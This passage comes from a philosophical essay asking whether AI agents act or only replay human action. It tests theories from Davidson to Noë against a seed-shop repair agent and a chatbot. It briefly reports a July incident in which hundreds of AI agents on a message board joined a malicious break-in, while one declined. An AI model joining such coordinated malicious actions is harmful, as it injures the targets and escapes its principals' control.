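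If the owner asks the chatbot why it recommended damp paper, it will probably reply that a test shows what share of the seeds are alive. That is a good reason for the advice, but it may have played no part in producing it. Timaite and Castelle point out in *Agents without Agency* that such explanations are trivially easy to get from a model afterwards, but that their relation to its earlier output is doubtful.

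It is easier to check why an agent acts if it writes down its reasons before each step. Someone could alter the written reason and see whether the agent still does the same thing. If it does, the agent was not acting on that reason.

Anscombe's condition also concerns the present, even though an answer to "Why?" may mention the past. A man who kills for revenge will mention what his victim did years ago, but that past act counts as his reason only because he is acting on it now.

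### Behaviour under the agent's guidance

Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) defines its subject as the contrast between what an agent does and "what merely happens to him", in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Mind and Reality*. Frankfurt thought the difference lay in what goes on during a movement, and that causal theories were wrong to locate it in what happened beforehand.

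On Harry Frankfurt's account, people act when they guide their own movements, even if they aren't constantly correcting them. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and touch nothing, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to step in. By contrast, when someone's pupils widen in the dark, the movement serves a purpose and adjusts to the light, but a mechanism in the person, rather than the person, guides it.

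Frankfurt also thought that spiders act. As an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a spider crossing a table directly controls its legs, and their movements have a purpose for it. Frankfurt used this against theories that make action depend on faculties spiders lack, such as forming intentions. *Mind and Reality* raises the question of whether we are sure that spiders lack these faculties. Either way, the spider is a difficult case for the replay argument. It inherits nearly all of its web-building from earlier spiders, but we still say that the spider, rather than its ancestors, spins the web.

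The seed-shop agent tracked whether each repair had worked and changed course when one hadn't, which looks like guidance. The chatbot guides its answer only in the limited sense that each token depends on the ones before it and the answer can change direction halfway through. Once the answer is finished, the chatbot can't find out whether the seeds sprouted unless someone tells it.

It remains unclear whether the agent guides its behaviour or a mechanism inside it does. An email program that automatically resends a message is more like the pupil of an eye adjusting to light. When the agent gave up on the restart and looked for another cause, it drew on all the information it had, including the task, the log and its notes, so this behaviour is a better candidate for guidance by the whole system. But Frankfurt offers no test for such a case, and someone who thinks the agent is nothing but mechanisms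 will compare all of its behaviour to the pupil's.

### Settling what was still open

Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) sets a condition that is much harder for a machine to meet. *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (Steward 2014) begins by contrasting an animal with a brick. A brick breaks a window only because something made it fly there. Earlier events also influence an animal, but the animal itself turns that influence into movement and has discretion over the details. For Steward, to act is to settle, at the time, whether something will happen, which is impossible if earlier events have already settled it.

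Steward applies this to a wide range of animals, and to things people do from habit or without thinking, so she doesn't define action by decision or intention. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Do Animals Have Free Will?* illustrates the same idea with rust. Water has a power to rust iron, but it can't exercise that power in the full sense, because it can't avoid rusting iron when oxygen is present.

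Her condition is that the past must have left a matter open and the actor must settle it now. "The past" here means everything that has ever happened, and human deeds have no special place in it. Training that only influenced a system would be no more of an obstacle to meeting this condition than a person's upbringing is.

Under Steward's condition, someone whose character makes it inconceivable that they would take a bribe still acts in refusing one, as long as nothing necessitated that particular refusal. So an AI agent that declined to join a break-in a hundred times out of a hundred wouldn't fail the condition for that reason alone.

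She doesn't discuss AI in the summary of her book, so a verdict has to be worked out from her principles. The random draw that picks each token usually doesn't leave the output open, because most programs get their random numbers from a formula, and the same starting number produces the same draws. Small hardware variations aside, that number, the weights and the input text settle what the model will write.

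Engineers could replace the formula with a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, so that nothing settled the letter in advance. This wouldn't be enough for Steward, who says that chance events among particles do nothing by themselves to explain agency. She thinks the whole animal must be able to organise its parts, and fears that agency would disappear if each part only did what its neighbours made it do. Engineers design the parts of a computer to work this way.

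The chatbot and the agent both fail this standard, as would a computer that had never processed human text. This conclusion depends on her account of how a whole can affect its parts, which she admits is "very far from being the last word".

### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactive theories explain minds in terms of what living things do to maintain themselves in their surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde applied this approach to agency in "Defining Agency" (2009). They objected that definitions like Russell and Norvig's "rely on additional undefined terms" such as perception and goal (quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*).

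Other theories of agency require an actor to meet three conditions. Individuality requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. Asymmetry requires it to be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings, and not just respond to them. Normativity requires it to regulate those interactions by its own norms, so that they can go well or badly for it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and will die if it never finds food.

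Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argued in "Transforming Agency" (2024) that large language models do not meet these conditions, describing ChatGPT as a library that talks. A model's activity neither produces it nor directly affects it, and the model generates no norms or goals of its own. They think it also partly fails the asymmetry condition, because it isn't the origin and sustained source of its interactions.

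This is convincing for the tomato-seed chatbot, whose weights don't change during the conversation. The seed-shop agent does better on asymmetry, because it kept working all night and approached the maintainer unprompted. It also has a trace of individuality, since the notes it wrote affected what it did next.

But the agent fails the normativity requirement. It kept the shop going, and would itself have been no worse off if the shop had stayed down until morning. Reinforcement learning doesn't change this, because the score measures success at a task that developers chose, not at staying in existence.

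Suppose the owner made the agent earn the money for its own server by doing odd jobs. It would then contribute to keeping itself going, and a badly done job could be bad for it in some sense. Enactivists could answer that a cell continually rebuilds the material it is made of, whereas the agent would be buying electricity and machines that others made. It isn't obvious why paying for maintenance should count for so much less than carrying it out, since people also survive mostly on what others produce. (They do, however, digest it themselves.)

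A system can meet the requirement that its norms be its own even if people designed it, as a laboratory organism shows. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome from chemicals, following a sequence stored in a computer, and put it into a cell, which grew and divided. People had chosen that genome, but a shortage of food was bad for the resulting bacteria regardless of what anyone had wanted. Popa, who would explain artificial organisms by the aims of the research project, might disagree. On the enactive account, though, the bacteria are agents because of how they maintain themselves now, and the seed-shop agent falls short because it lacks such activity, whatever it was trained on.

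### Systems that respond to what their behaviour achieves

Functional accounts define agency by what a system does with information, whatever the system is made of. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in "Discovering Agents" (2022) that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule that links situations to behaviour. Let $M$ stand for how actions lead to outcomes, $M'$ for a changed version of this, and $\pi_M$ for the policy that the system has under $M$. In its simplest form, the condition is that for some relevant change

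$$\pi_M \neq \pi_{M'}$$

and that the policy differs because the actions achieve something different.

Suppose a restart cures 90 per cent of a shop's faults, restoring older software cures 20 per cent, and a system tries the restart first. Engineers then swap the two cure rates. The system meets the condition if it would now try restoring the older software first, but not if it would still start with the restart.

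The answer depends on when the system has a chance to adapt. If engineers repeated the agent's reinforcement learning after swapping the figures, training would favour restoring the software. Repeating imitation learning on the same text would change nothing. After training, a system can adapt only by using information it receives. The seed-shop agent did this when the restart failed, and the chatbot could do it if the owner reported that its advice hadn't worked.

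So the condition can concern either the past or the present. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* restates it for systems that are "aware that their decisions influenced the world in a different way", so it is more naturally read as concerning the present. The paper then divides the condition into three parts: producing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition because its designers fixed its response to temperature and it cannot change that response.

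The same paper credits a language model only with correlations between prompts and responses, whereas it says a self-driving car has a model of how steering and braking change its position. That may be fair for a chatbot discussing seeds, but an agent that tries a repair, reads the result and switches to another at least behaves as though it represents the effects of its actions. The paper also states that its standard covers independence in choosing means, not in setting one's own ends.

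Luciano Floridi also takes the functional view. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, quotes his 2023 claim that AI has "decoupled the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent". In a 2025 article, Floridi argued that AI is a new form of agency, not of intelligence, and that many kinds of thing can have agency. He and J. W. Sanders had set three criteria for agency in 2004: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Floridi applies the idea to ChatGPT, so the tomato-seed chatbot presumably qualifies as an agent, and the seed-shop agent qualifies more easily.

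Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start from the same three criteria and conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency. Their model of an agent is the bacterium. They argue that AI systems only pursue objectives that people specified beforehand and cannot learn from experience as it happens. The point about learning is right about the weights, but the seed-shop agent did change its approach because of what happened that night. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether adaptation has to change the system permanently, and the three criteria don't settle that.

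Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, defines agency even more broadly, as the ability to influence an environment and bring about effects. He adds that agency implies authorship, which separates it from mere causation, and that authorship can be impersonal. Without a test for impersonal authorship, his account does not clearly rule out counting a landslide as an agent.

In "Understanding Artificial Agency", Leonard Dung describes a system by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. These are all present abilities, and he sets no single threshold for agency. The chatbot affects the tomato seeds only through the owner and hardly plans at all. The seed-shop agent affects the world more directly and plans further ahead, though its plans cover a single night. Such a profile is more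 informative than a yes or no, but the maintainer can't use it to determine whether the agent wrote the letter.

### Agency among people

The anthropologist Laura Ahearn, whom Timaite and Castelle quote, objected to talk of having more or less agency because "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Social scientists have mostly been interested in how agency works among people, and some deny that anyone has it alone.

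Mustafa Emirbayer and Ann Mische's "What Is Agency?" (1998) describes three elements of human action. People take up habits of thought and behaviour from the past, imagine possible futures, and judge what the present situation requires. Emirbayer and Mische find all three in any concrete action, though in different proportions. Someone driving to work relies mostly on habit, while someone planning a strike relies more on imagination.

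On this account, habit is part of agency. A system that draws on its past is merely replaying it only if it neither looks ahead nor judges its present situation. The seed-shop agent showed something like judgement when it gave up on the restart, and something like foresight when it suggested a correction to the software. The chatbot applied general knowledge to a particular packet of seeds, but this needed very little foresight. Emirbayer and Mische had in mind people who form projects within lasting relationships, and one night's errands are a limited version of that.

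Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to each other, and that it makes no sense without accountability. They draw on the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexible agents control their behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountable agents have rights and duties, and others can praise or blame them. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of AI agents from the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one included any element of accountability.

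They suggest testing these ideas on today's products by asking whether you would blame an AI agent for a failure, consider it truly answerable for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They expect at least some of this to sound absurd. Blame in particular seems pointless to them when a model doesn't keep learning from what happens to it. By their standard, neither the chatbot nor the seed-shop agent currently has agency, except to people who already treat it as an agent.

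This condition also concerns the present, but it is about how others treat a system, not how the system is organised. Timaite and Castelle mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars, which they regard as a licence for a limited kind of agency. A car whose permit ended at midnight would steer just as well a minute later. It would have lost its agency if agency is a licence, but not if agency is the capacity to act. The replay argument is about capacity, so an account of agency as a licence does not answer it.

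AI agents that hold each other to account pose a further difficulty. On the message board in July, agents gave each other assignments and wrote about honouring commitments. Timaite and Castelle could reply that "not all entities can grant agency", a remark they quote from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues. But then something must qualify people to grant agency before anyone has granted it to them, and that looks very much like a property people have.

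### Whether belief and concern can be second-hand

Most of these conditions concern how a system works, or how others treat it, while it is behaving. The storage premise doesn't settle whether a system meets them, because it is equally true of the chatbot and the seed-shop agent, yet the two are classified differently under several of the accounts.

Critics of machine agency can accept that acting depends on having beliefs, desires or concerns now, but argue that the past still matters because nothing can get these second-hand. On this view, a system trained on human text would contain other people's beliefs and desires but have none of its own.

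Davidson gave this reply some support. In a lecture published in 1987, he imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson held that it recognises nobody and means nothing by its words, because it never learned them in the presence of the things they stand for. So history matters in his theory of belief, although his theory of action is about present causes. A language model does have a history, but almost everything it contains about tomatoes and servers came from what people wrote.

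Most people know Antarctica only from what others have said or shown them, but they still have beliefs about it. In the seed shop, the belief that mattered was that the evening's update had broken the postage calculation. If the agent had this belief, it got it first-hand, from the server's error log.

John Searle would have denied that a computer has beliefs, because he thought that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. But his objection applies equally to a computer that had learned nothing from people, so it doesn't depend on the storage premise.

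On desires and values, Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression. They argue that training imposes values on the systems and that the systems can't critically revise them. However, they make this comparison when discussing full autonomy, which requires values that are authentically one's own. A man whose father raised him to obey may lack autonomy when he joins the family firm, but joining it is still something he does. Striano thinks blaming trainers for everything a machine goes on to do would be like holding his parents or schoolteachers responsible for his article. Dretske and Butlin do require an agent to have a history of learning, but reinforcement learning provides one.

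Concern is harder to account for. The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn. One person can pass on a fact or an instruction to another, but telling someone that a shop matters doesn't make it matter to them. Enactivists argue that things matter to living beings because living beings can die. The agent had nothing comparable at stake that night.

An employee who doesn't care about the shop can still repair it, so action doesn't require concern for that particular result. But the employee presumably cares about something, such as being paid or getting to bed, while the AI agent may care about nothing. The enactive account and the functional ones disagree mainly about whether an actor must care about anything at all. Davidson's broad notion of a pro attitude is compatible with either answer.

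If Haugeland and the enactivists are right, the agent doesn't act, because nothing matters to it now. The same would be true of a machine that had assembled itself by chance. Training on human text would instead explain how a system without concerns can write as if it had them, so what a model writes about its own concerns is poor evidence of whether it has any.

### The accounts side by side

Davidson, Anscombe, Frankfurt, Steward, and Emirbayer and Mische do not discuss language models in these works, so the verdicts in their rows are inferences. The verdicts for Davidson and Anscombe also depend on the assumption that a state can count as a belief or a reason because of what it does in the system.

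| Account | What an actor needs | Past or present | Chatbot | Agent trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Beliefs and pro attitudes that cause the behaviour in the right way | Present | Doubtful | Yes, if its states count as beliefs and pro attitudes |
| Anscombe | Behaviour to which "Why?" applies, asking for the actor's reason | Present | Doubtful; its explanations may come afterwards | Partly, if its stated reasons make a difference |
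| Frankfurt | Guidance of the behaviour while it is going on | Present | Only of its own wording | Probably, unless only a mechanism inside it is guiding |
| Steward | Settling something that earlier events left open | Both | No | No |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | Present | No | No; closest on asymmetry |
| Kenton and colleagues | A policy that would change if actions had different effects | Either, depending on whether training counts | Weakly, within a conversation | Yes |
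| Floridi | Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, without intelligence | Present | Yes | Yes |
| Dung | No single threshold; several abilities that come in degrees | Present | Low | Higher |
| Emirbayer and Mische | Habit, projection of a future and present judgement | All of these, plus the future | Mostly habit, some judgement | A thin version of each |
| Timaite and Castelle | Others who hold it accountable | Present, in its relations with others | Not at present | Not at present |

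## Whether the same argument would show that humans do not act

The suspicion that a machine can contribute nothing of its own is older than any working computer. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform.

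In an earlier note, Lovelace wrote that the engine could solve a problem nobody had solved, provided that somebody knew the steps. One of her examples was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 of the numbers that describe it, and their results agreed exactly for only 101. She expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation, which she thought were the most common source of such discrepancies. For Lovelace, a machine could produce a result nobody knew and still originate nothing, because people had supplied the method. Someone who accepts that an AI system has proved a new theorem but still calls the proof a replay takes much the same position.

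### Turing on surprise and teaching

Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He thought her judgment was fair, since nothing about the machines of her time suggested that one could learn. But some people had turned her remark into the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had predicted in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong.

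Surprise proves little about whether something is acting. If Turing misjudged a voltage, his surprise was evidence of a mistake in his calculation, and a kettle that boils dry can also surprise its owner. An action also doesn't have to be surprising. A man who orders the same soup every Friday is acting, even though his order surprises nobody.

Turing thought people deny that machines can surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. This assumption makes the "mere working out of consequences" seem worthless. The argument's first premise, which requires an action to be more than "merely the working out of what others did", invites the same mistake. A lawyer who spends an afternoon working out what an old statute implies for her client's fence does that work herself, even though Parliament wrote the statute and she adds nothing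 to it.

Another version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He had no evidence that human originality is only this, and didn't claim to have any. But his question means that anyone who treats a taught machine differently from a taught person has to justify the difference.

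Turing also proposed that engineers write a program to simulate a child's mind, which would be simpler than simulating an adult's, and then educate it. He compared the child machine's design to heredity, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He was right, but this doesn't refute the storage premise, because a teacher can teach a pupil without knowing what effect her lessons had inside the pupil.

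He then compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile. In a small pile, the disturbance a neutron causes dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. If each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, a single idea leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 ideas altogether. If each prompts more than one, the total grows without limit. Turing thought that most human minds were below the critical size, and asked whether a machine could be above it.

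The message board in the July break-in looks like such a case, since one agent's request for ideas drew in more than 50 others within hours. But a rumour can spread just as fast without being able to act. Turing said that the comparison wasn't a convincing argument. It does show how easily a demand for originality can exclude people, because he estimated that most humans are below the critical size, and they wouldn't count as actors if acting required being above it.

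### Putting a person in the machine's place

Suppose a programmer called Nadia, rather than the AI agent, is looking after the seed shop on the night the checkout page fails. She traces the fault to the postage software, restores the older version and writes to the maintainer. Her patience comes partly from her genes, and her politeness from her mother. Colleagues taught her how servers work, and the custom of reporting faults developed among programmers she has never met. The error log is new to her, but it was new to the agent too. If the agent didn't write its letter because its dispositions came from others, then Nadia didn't write hers either.

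One reply is that a disposition fails to be one's own only if it came from other people. Nobody designed Nadia's genes, whereas people produced everything the agent learned from. But it is hard to see why a disposition should be more her own because it came from nobody. If one sister always checks the gas before going out because of an inborn anxiety, and another does so because their grandmother drilled her, both are acting when they check it.

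Sheepdogs are an even clearer case. Shepherds bred them over centuries to circle and stare at sheep, and a shepherd then trains each dog, but nobody thinks this means the dog isn't the one herding the sheep.

### Dennett's robot

In a 1987 thought experiment, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. A capsule can keep you unconscious until 2401, but it needs energy and protection. A fixed shelter could not get out of the way if somebody decided to build a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

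You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. It must look for energy, avoid danger and decide whether to cooperate with robots protecting other sleepers. It may spend a century on a project you would have thought foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission to protect you.

Many philosophers would say that the robot only behaves *as if* it planned and decided, because it has no intentionality of its own. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as thoughts and words are. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it that way, so its intentionality is derived. On this view, any intentionality in the robot is also derived, since its purposes come from its owner.

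Dennett replies that our own purposes would then be derived too. He draws on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Evolution shaped us in ways that helped our genes spread, but we can adopt aims of our own, much as the robot can depart from its owner's. If the origin of the robot's purposes means that it never really plans, the same is true of us.

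Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalled being dumbfounded that philosophers had dismissed this idea as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that part of the biology is controversial. A programmer's design explains why a program has the features it has. For Dennett's comparison to work, natural selection must explain our features in the same way. But the philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that selection only removes organisms and doesn't create their traits.

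Suppose a mouse is born with a mutation that gives her sharper hearing, and a cat eats her brother, who lacks it. Her daughter inherits the sharper hearing. According to Sober, mutation and inheritance, not selection, explain the daughter's hearing, because she would hear just as well if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay concludes that Dennett has to take a side in this unresolved dispute.

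This is a real difficulty for the claim that natural selection designed us, but the comparison with machines doesn't depend on that claim. Whatever explains the young mouse's ears, she didn't give them to herself. The replay argument applies to humans as long as we didn't create the dispositions we start with.

According to Dennett, Dretske suggested another way out, which was that an artefact couldn't have intentionality of its own when it was created but could acquire it by learning. Dennett rejected this, partly because of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that any endpoint for the learning period would be arbitrary. But even if Dretske was right, his condition would not exclude machines that learn.

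### A life planned before birth

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a person who was designed to carry out a plan. The example can be used to test one possible reason for thinking that people can act and machines can't, which is that a programmer has a plan before the program exists, while natural selection involves no plan. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she calculates what kind of person would bring it about, assembles a zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he weighs his reasons, decides what is best and does exactly what Diana planned.

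Mele uses the story to ask whether Ernie is free and morally responsible. If he isn't, other people in his universe seem no more free or responsible, since the past fixed their lives just as completely. The only difference is that no goddess intended their lives to go as they do. Mele takes no position on whether determinism rules out freedom.

Suppose the event Diana planned is a letter from Ernie to his estranged brother. People may disagree about whether he deserves credit for it, but it is hard to deny that he wrote it. He thought about what to say and chose the words, whereas Diana only made sure there would be a letter.

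The seed-shop agent's developers planned far less than Diana did. They had never heard of the shop, and the fault didn't exist when they finished training the agent. If Ernie's letter is his own even though Diana planned it completely, then the developers' partial planning can't by itself show that the agent's letter isn't its own. The agent may still lack something Ernie has, such as reasons of its own, but that would be a fact about what the agent is like now.

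Galen Strawson reaches an even more sweeping conclusion about responsibility without assuming a planner or determinism. In "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994), he argues that what people do for reasons depends on how they are mentally. To be *ultimately* responsible for what they do, they would have to be responsible for being that way, which would require having chosen to be that way. But that choice would have depended on how they already were, so they would have to be responsible for that too, and so on without end.

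A pianist who became patient by practising needed some patience to begin. If we follow her history back far enough, we come to an infant who chose nothing. A random change in her character wouldn't be her doing either.

Strawson's argument starts from people acting for reasons and concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. To show that nobody acts, it would need the further premise that acting requires being the ultimate source of oneself. No animal or machine could meet that requirement either, even if it had never encountered a human being.

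Humans may be the source of themselves to a greater degree than machines are. The pianist helped to make herself patient, and she may have contributed much more to her character than the seed-shop agent did to its weights. But in some of its training exercises, the agent's own successes and failures also changed what it tended to do. A difference of degree would at most support the conclusion that she is more fully an actor than the agent.

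### Resisting what one inherits

In the *Aeon* essay *Rage against the machine*, the philosopher Alva Noë proposes a difference between people and computers that doesn't depend on where their behavior ultimately comes from. He writes that computers don't do anything, not even compute. In his view, people do things because something always bothers them, and they push back against the practices they inherit.

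Noë's main example is the piano, which existed before any of today's pianists were born. Learners have to adapt their posture and fingers to its keys. They can't do so completely, so they struggle, and Noë thinks music comes out of that struggle. Speakers likewise argue about words while using them, which changes the language. Noë calls this entanglement, because criticism of an activity is part of the activity.

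Noë accepts that people inherit most of what they work with. He mentions R. G. Collingwood's observation that no painter invented painting, and agrees that all of us are to some extent "recyclers and samplers". He denies that humans learn as language models do, but his main point is that people do something with their inheritance in the present.

A standard that makes resistance necessary for action may exclude too much human activity. Siddharth Muthukrishnan made this objection to a similar standard in a comment on *Computers plainly can't think* (2024), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Someone driving home isn't usually questioning the rules of the road, and someone absorbed in a mathematics problem isn't asking whether it is worth solving, but both are doing something. He added that if being able to raise such questions is enough, a language model could raise them too, for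 example by asking for clarification when a problem is badly worded.

Obedience is a stronger example of the same point. Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* is an exchange between Luka Zurkic, who largely follows Noë, and Andreas Matthias. Zurkic writes that AI depends on our instructions because it has no intrinsic need that sets it in motion. Matthias replies that soldiers, police officers and most employees also act on instructions rather than from any such need. His reply is only half convincing, since a soldier may obey because he needs his pay or fears prison. But a soldier who burns down a village without hesitation has certainly acted, even though he resisted nothing.

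Machines can also show something that looks like resistance. In July, one agent judged the break-in malicious and stayed out while hundreds of others joined. Its training may explain why, just as a Quaker upbringing may explain why someone refuses to fight, but that person's refusal is still their own. Calderonio argues that a machine can't object to its activation. That is true of the seed-shop agent, but people have no say in being conceived either.

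Noë also says that computers make no new games, which is a fairer test. AlphaGo Zero found new ways to play Go but didn't invent a game. The agents on the message board came closer when two of them set up personal mailboxes, though they were adapting a familiar idea. If failing this test means that the agents don't act, then most people don't act either, because very few ever invent a game that others play.

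### One life that matters

One of Noë's defenders on Leiter Reports thought the critics had missed the point. On this reading, Noë's point is that machines don't experience difficulty. Noë mentions children who play competitive chess and become so anxious that they feel sick. His defender argued that people struggle because they want to succeed, and that a machine can no more want to win at chess than it can want to eat. Another commenter replied that a machine writing its own program for learning the piano might rate Bach as hard and Busoni as diabolical. But a machine can rate a piece as hard without struggling with it, just as a lift can register that its load is too heavy without minding.

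A more plausible thought is that people live one life and care how it goes. Enactivists make a similar claim about living things in general. Caring is a present fact about someone, and we have little reason to think the seed-shop agent cares. Its owner can also copy it or restore an earlier state, so it doesn't have one life in the way Nadia does. A machine that had to keep itself running and couldn't be replaced or repaired would be more like her in this respect. It is much harder to tell whether anything would matter *to* that machine.

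Of the proposed differences, the requirement that an agent care about something excludes the fewest humans, but it doesn't help the storage premise. A girl who loves birds because her grandfather took her to the marsh every Sunday loves them as much as if she had come to them on her own. If an agent cares about nothing, the problem can't be that its concerns came from others, because it has none.

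Acting may also not always require caring about one's life. A man in deep despair may no longer care what becomes of him and still get up to answer the door. If his getting up is taken as evidence that he must still care a little, then the seed-shop agent's behavior could be evidence of caring too.

### Being an individual from the start

Ohly's claim that a child is an individual from the beginning is mainly about the child's past. He argues that a child who began blank could never become itself, because it would remain what its surroundings made of it. Turing pictured the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Developmental psychologists would now say that much more is present at the start, but even if Turing had been right, we wouldn't conclude that children never act.

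A neural network doesn't begin as a blank either. Its starting weights are random and don't come from anyone's writing, and two networks with different starting weights will generally differ even after training on the same text. Ohly wouldn't accept this as individuality, and few people would. So a distinctive starting point isn't enough for individuality, and he must require something more.

### Settling what happens

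Steward requires an actor to settle something that earlier events left open, so whether someone meets the requirement depends on the past as well as the present. Ordinary software fails it, and so do people if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do.

Nobody knows whether the same argument would show that humans do not act. Turing discussed an argument that humans can't be machines because no set of rules says what a person should do in every situation, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. He replied that this confuses rules of conduct, which people can follow consciously, with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may have no complete set of rules and still obey laws. Turing added that we could never search long enough to be sure there were no such laws.

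That people are hard to predict doesn't show that there are no such laws, either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. The program determined every reply, yet he defied anyone to study its answers and then predict its reply to a number nobody had tried.

Steward argues in the other direction, from the premise that animals clearly act to the conclusion that the past doesn't determine everything. If she is right, humans act and today's computers don't, though not because the computers were trained on human text.

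### What the comparison costs the replay argument

Defenders of the replay argument can stop using the storage premise against machine action without accepting that machines act. They could argue instead that nothing matters to the seed-shop agent, or that the agent settles nothing, but they would need evidence about how such systems work now.

A defender of the replay argument could instead keep the premise and accept a standard for action that humans may fail. They could consistently hold that genes, parents and teachers did everything we call ours, and that Nadia no more wrote to the maintainer than the agent did. But then the argument could no longer show what it was meant to show, that describing a machine's behaviour as action identifies the wrong doer. If nobody ever acts, the programmers whose writing trained the agent didn't act either, and there is no stored human action for it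 to replay.

People would also still need a word to distinguish what Nadia does when she writes a letter from what happens in her when she digests her dinner. They would then have to decide whether that word applied to the agent's letter too, and they couldn't rule it out on the grounds that the agent's dispositions came from others, because Nadia's did too.
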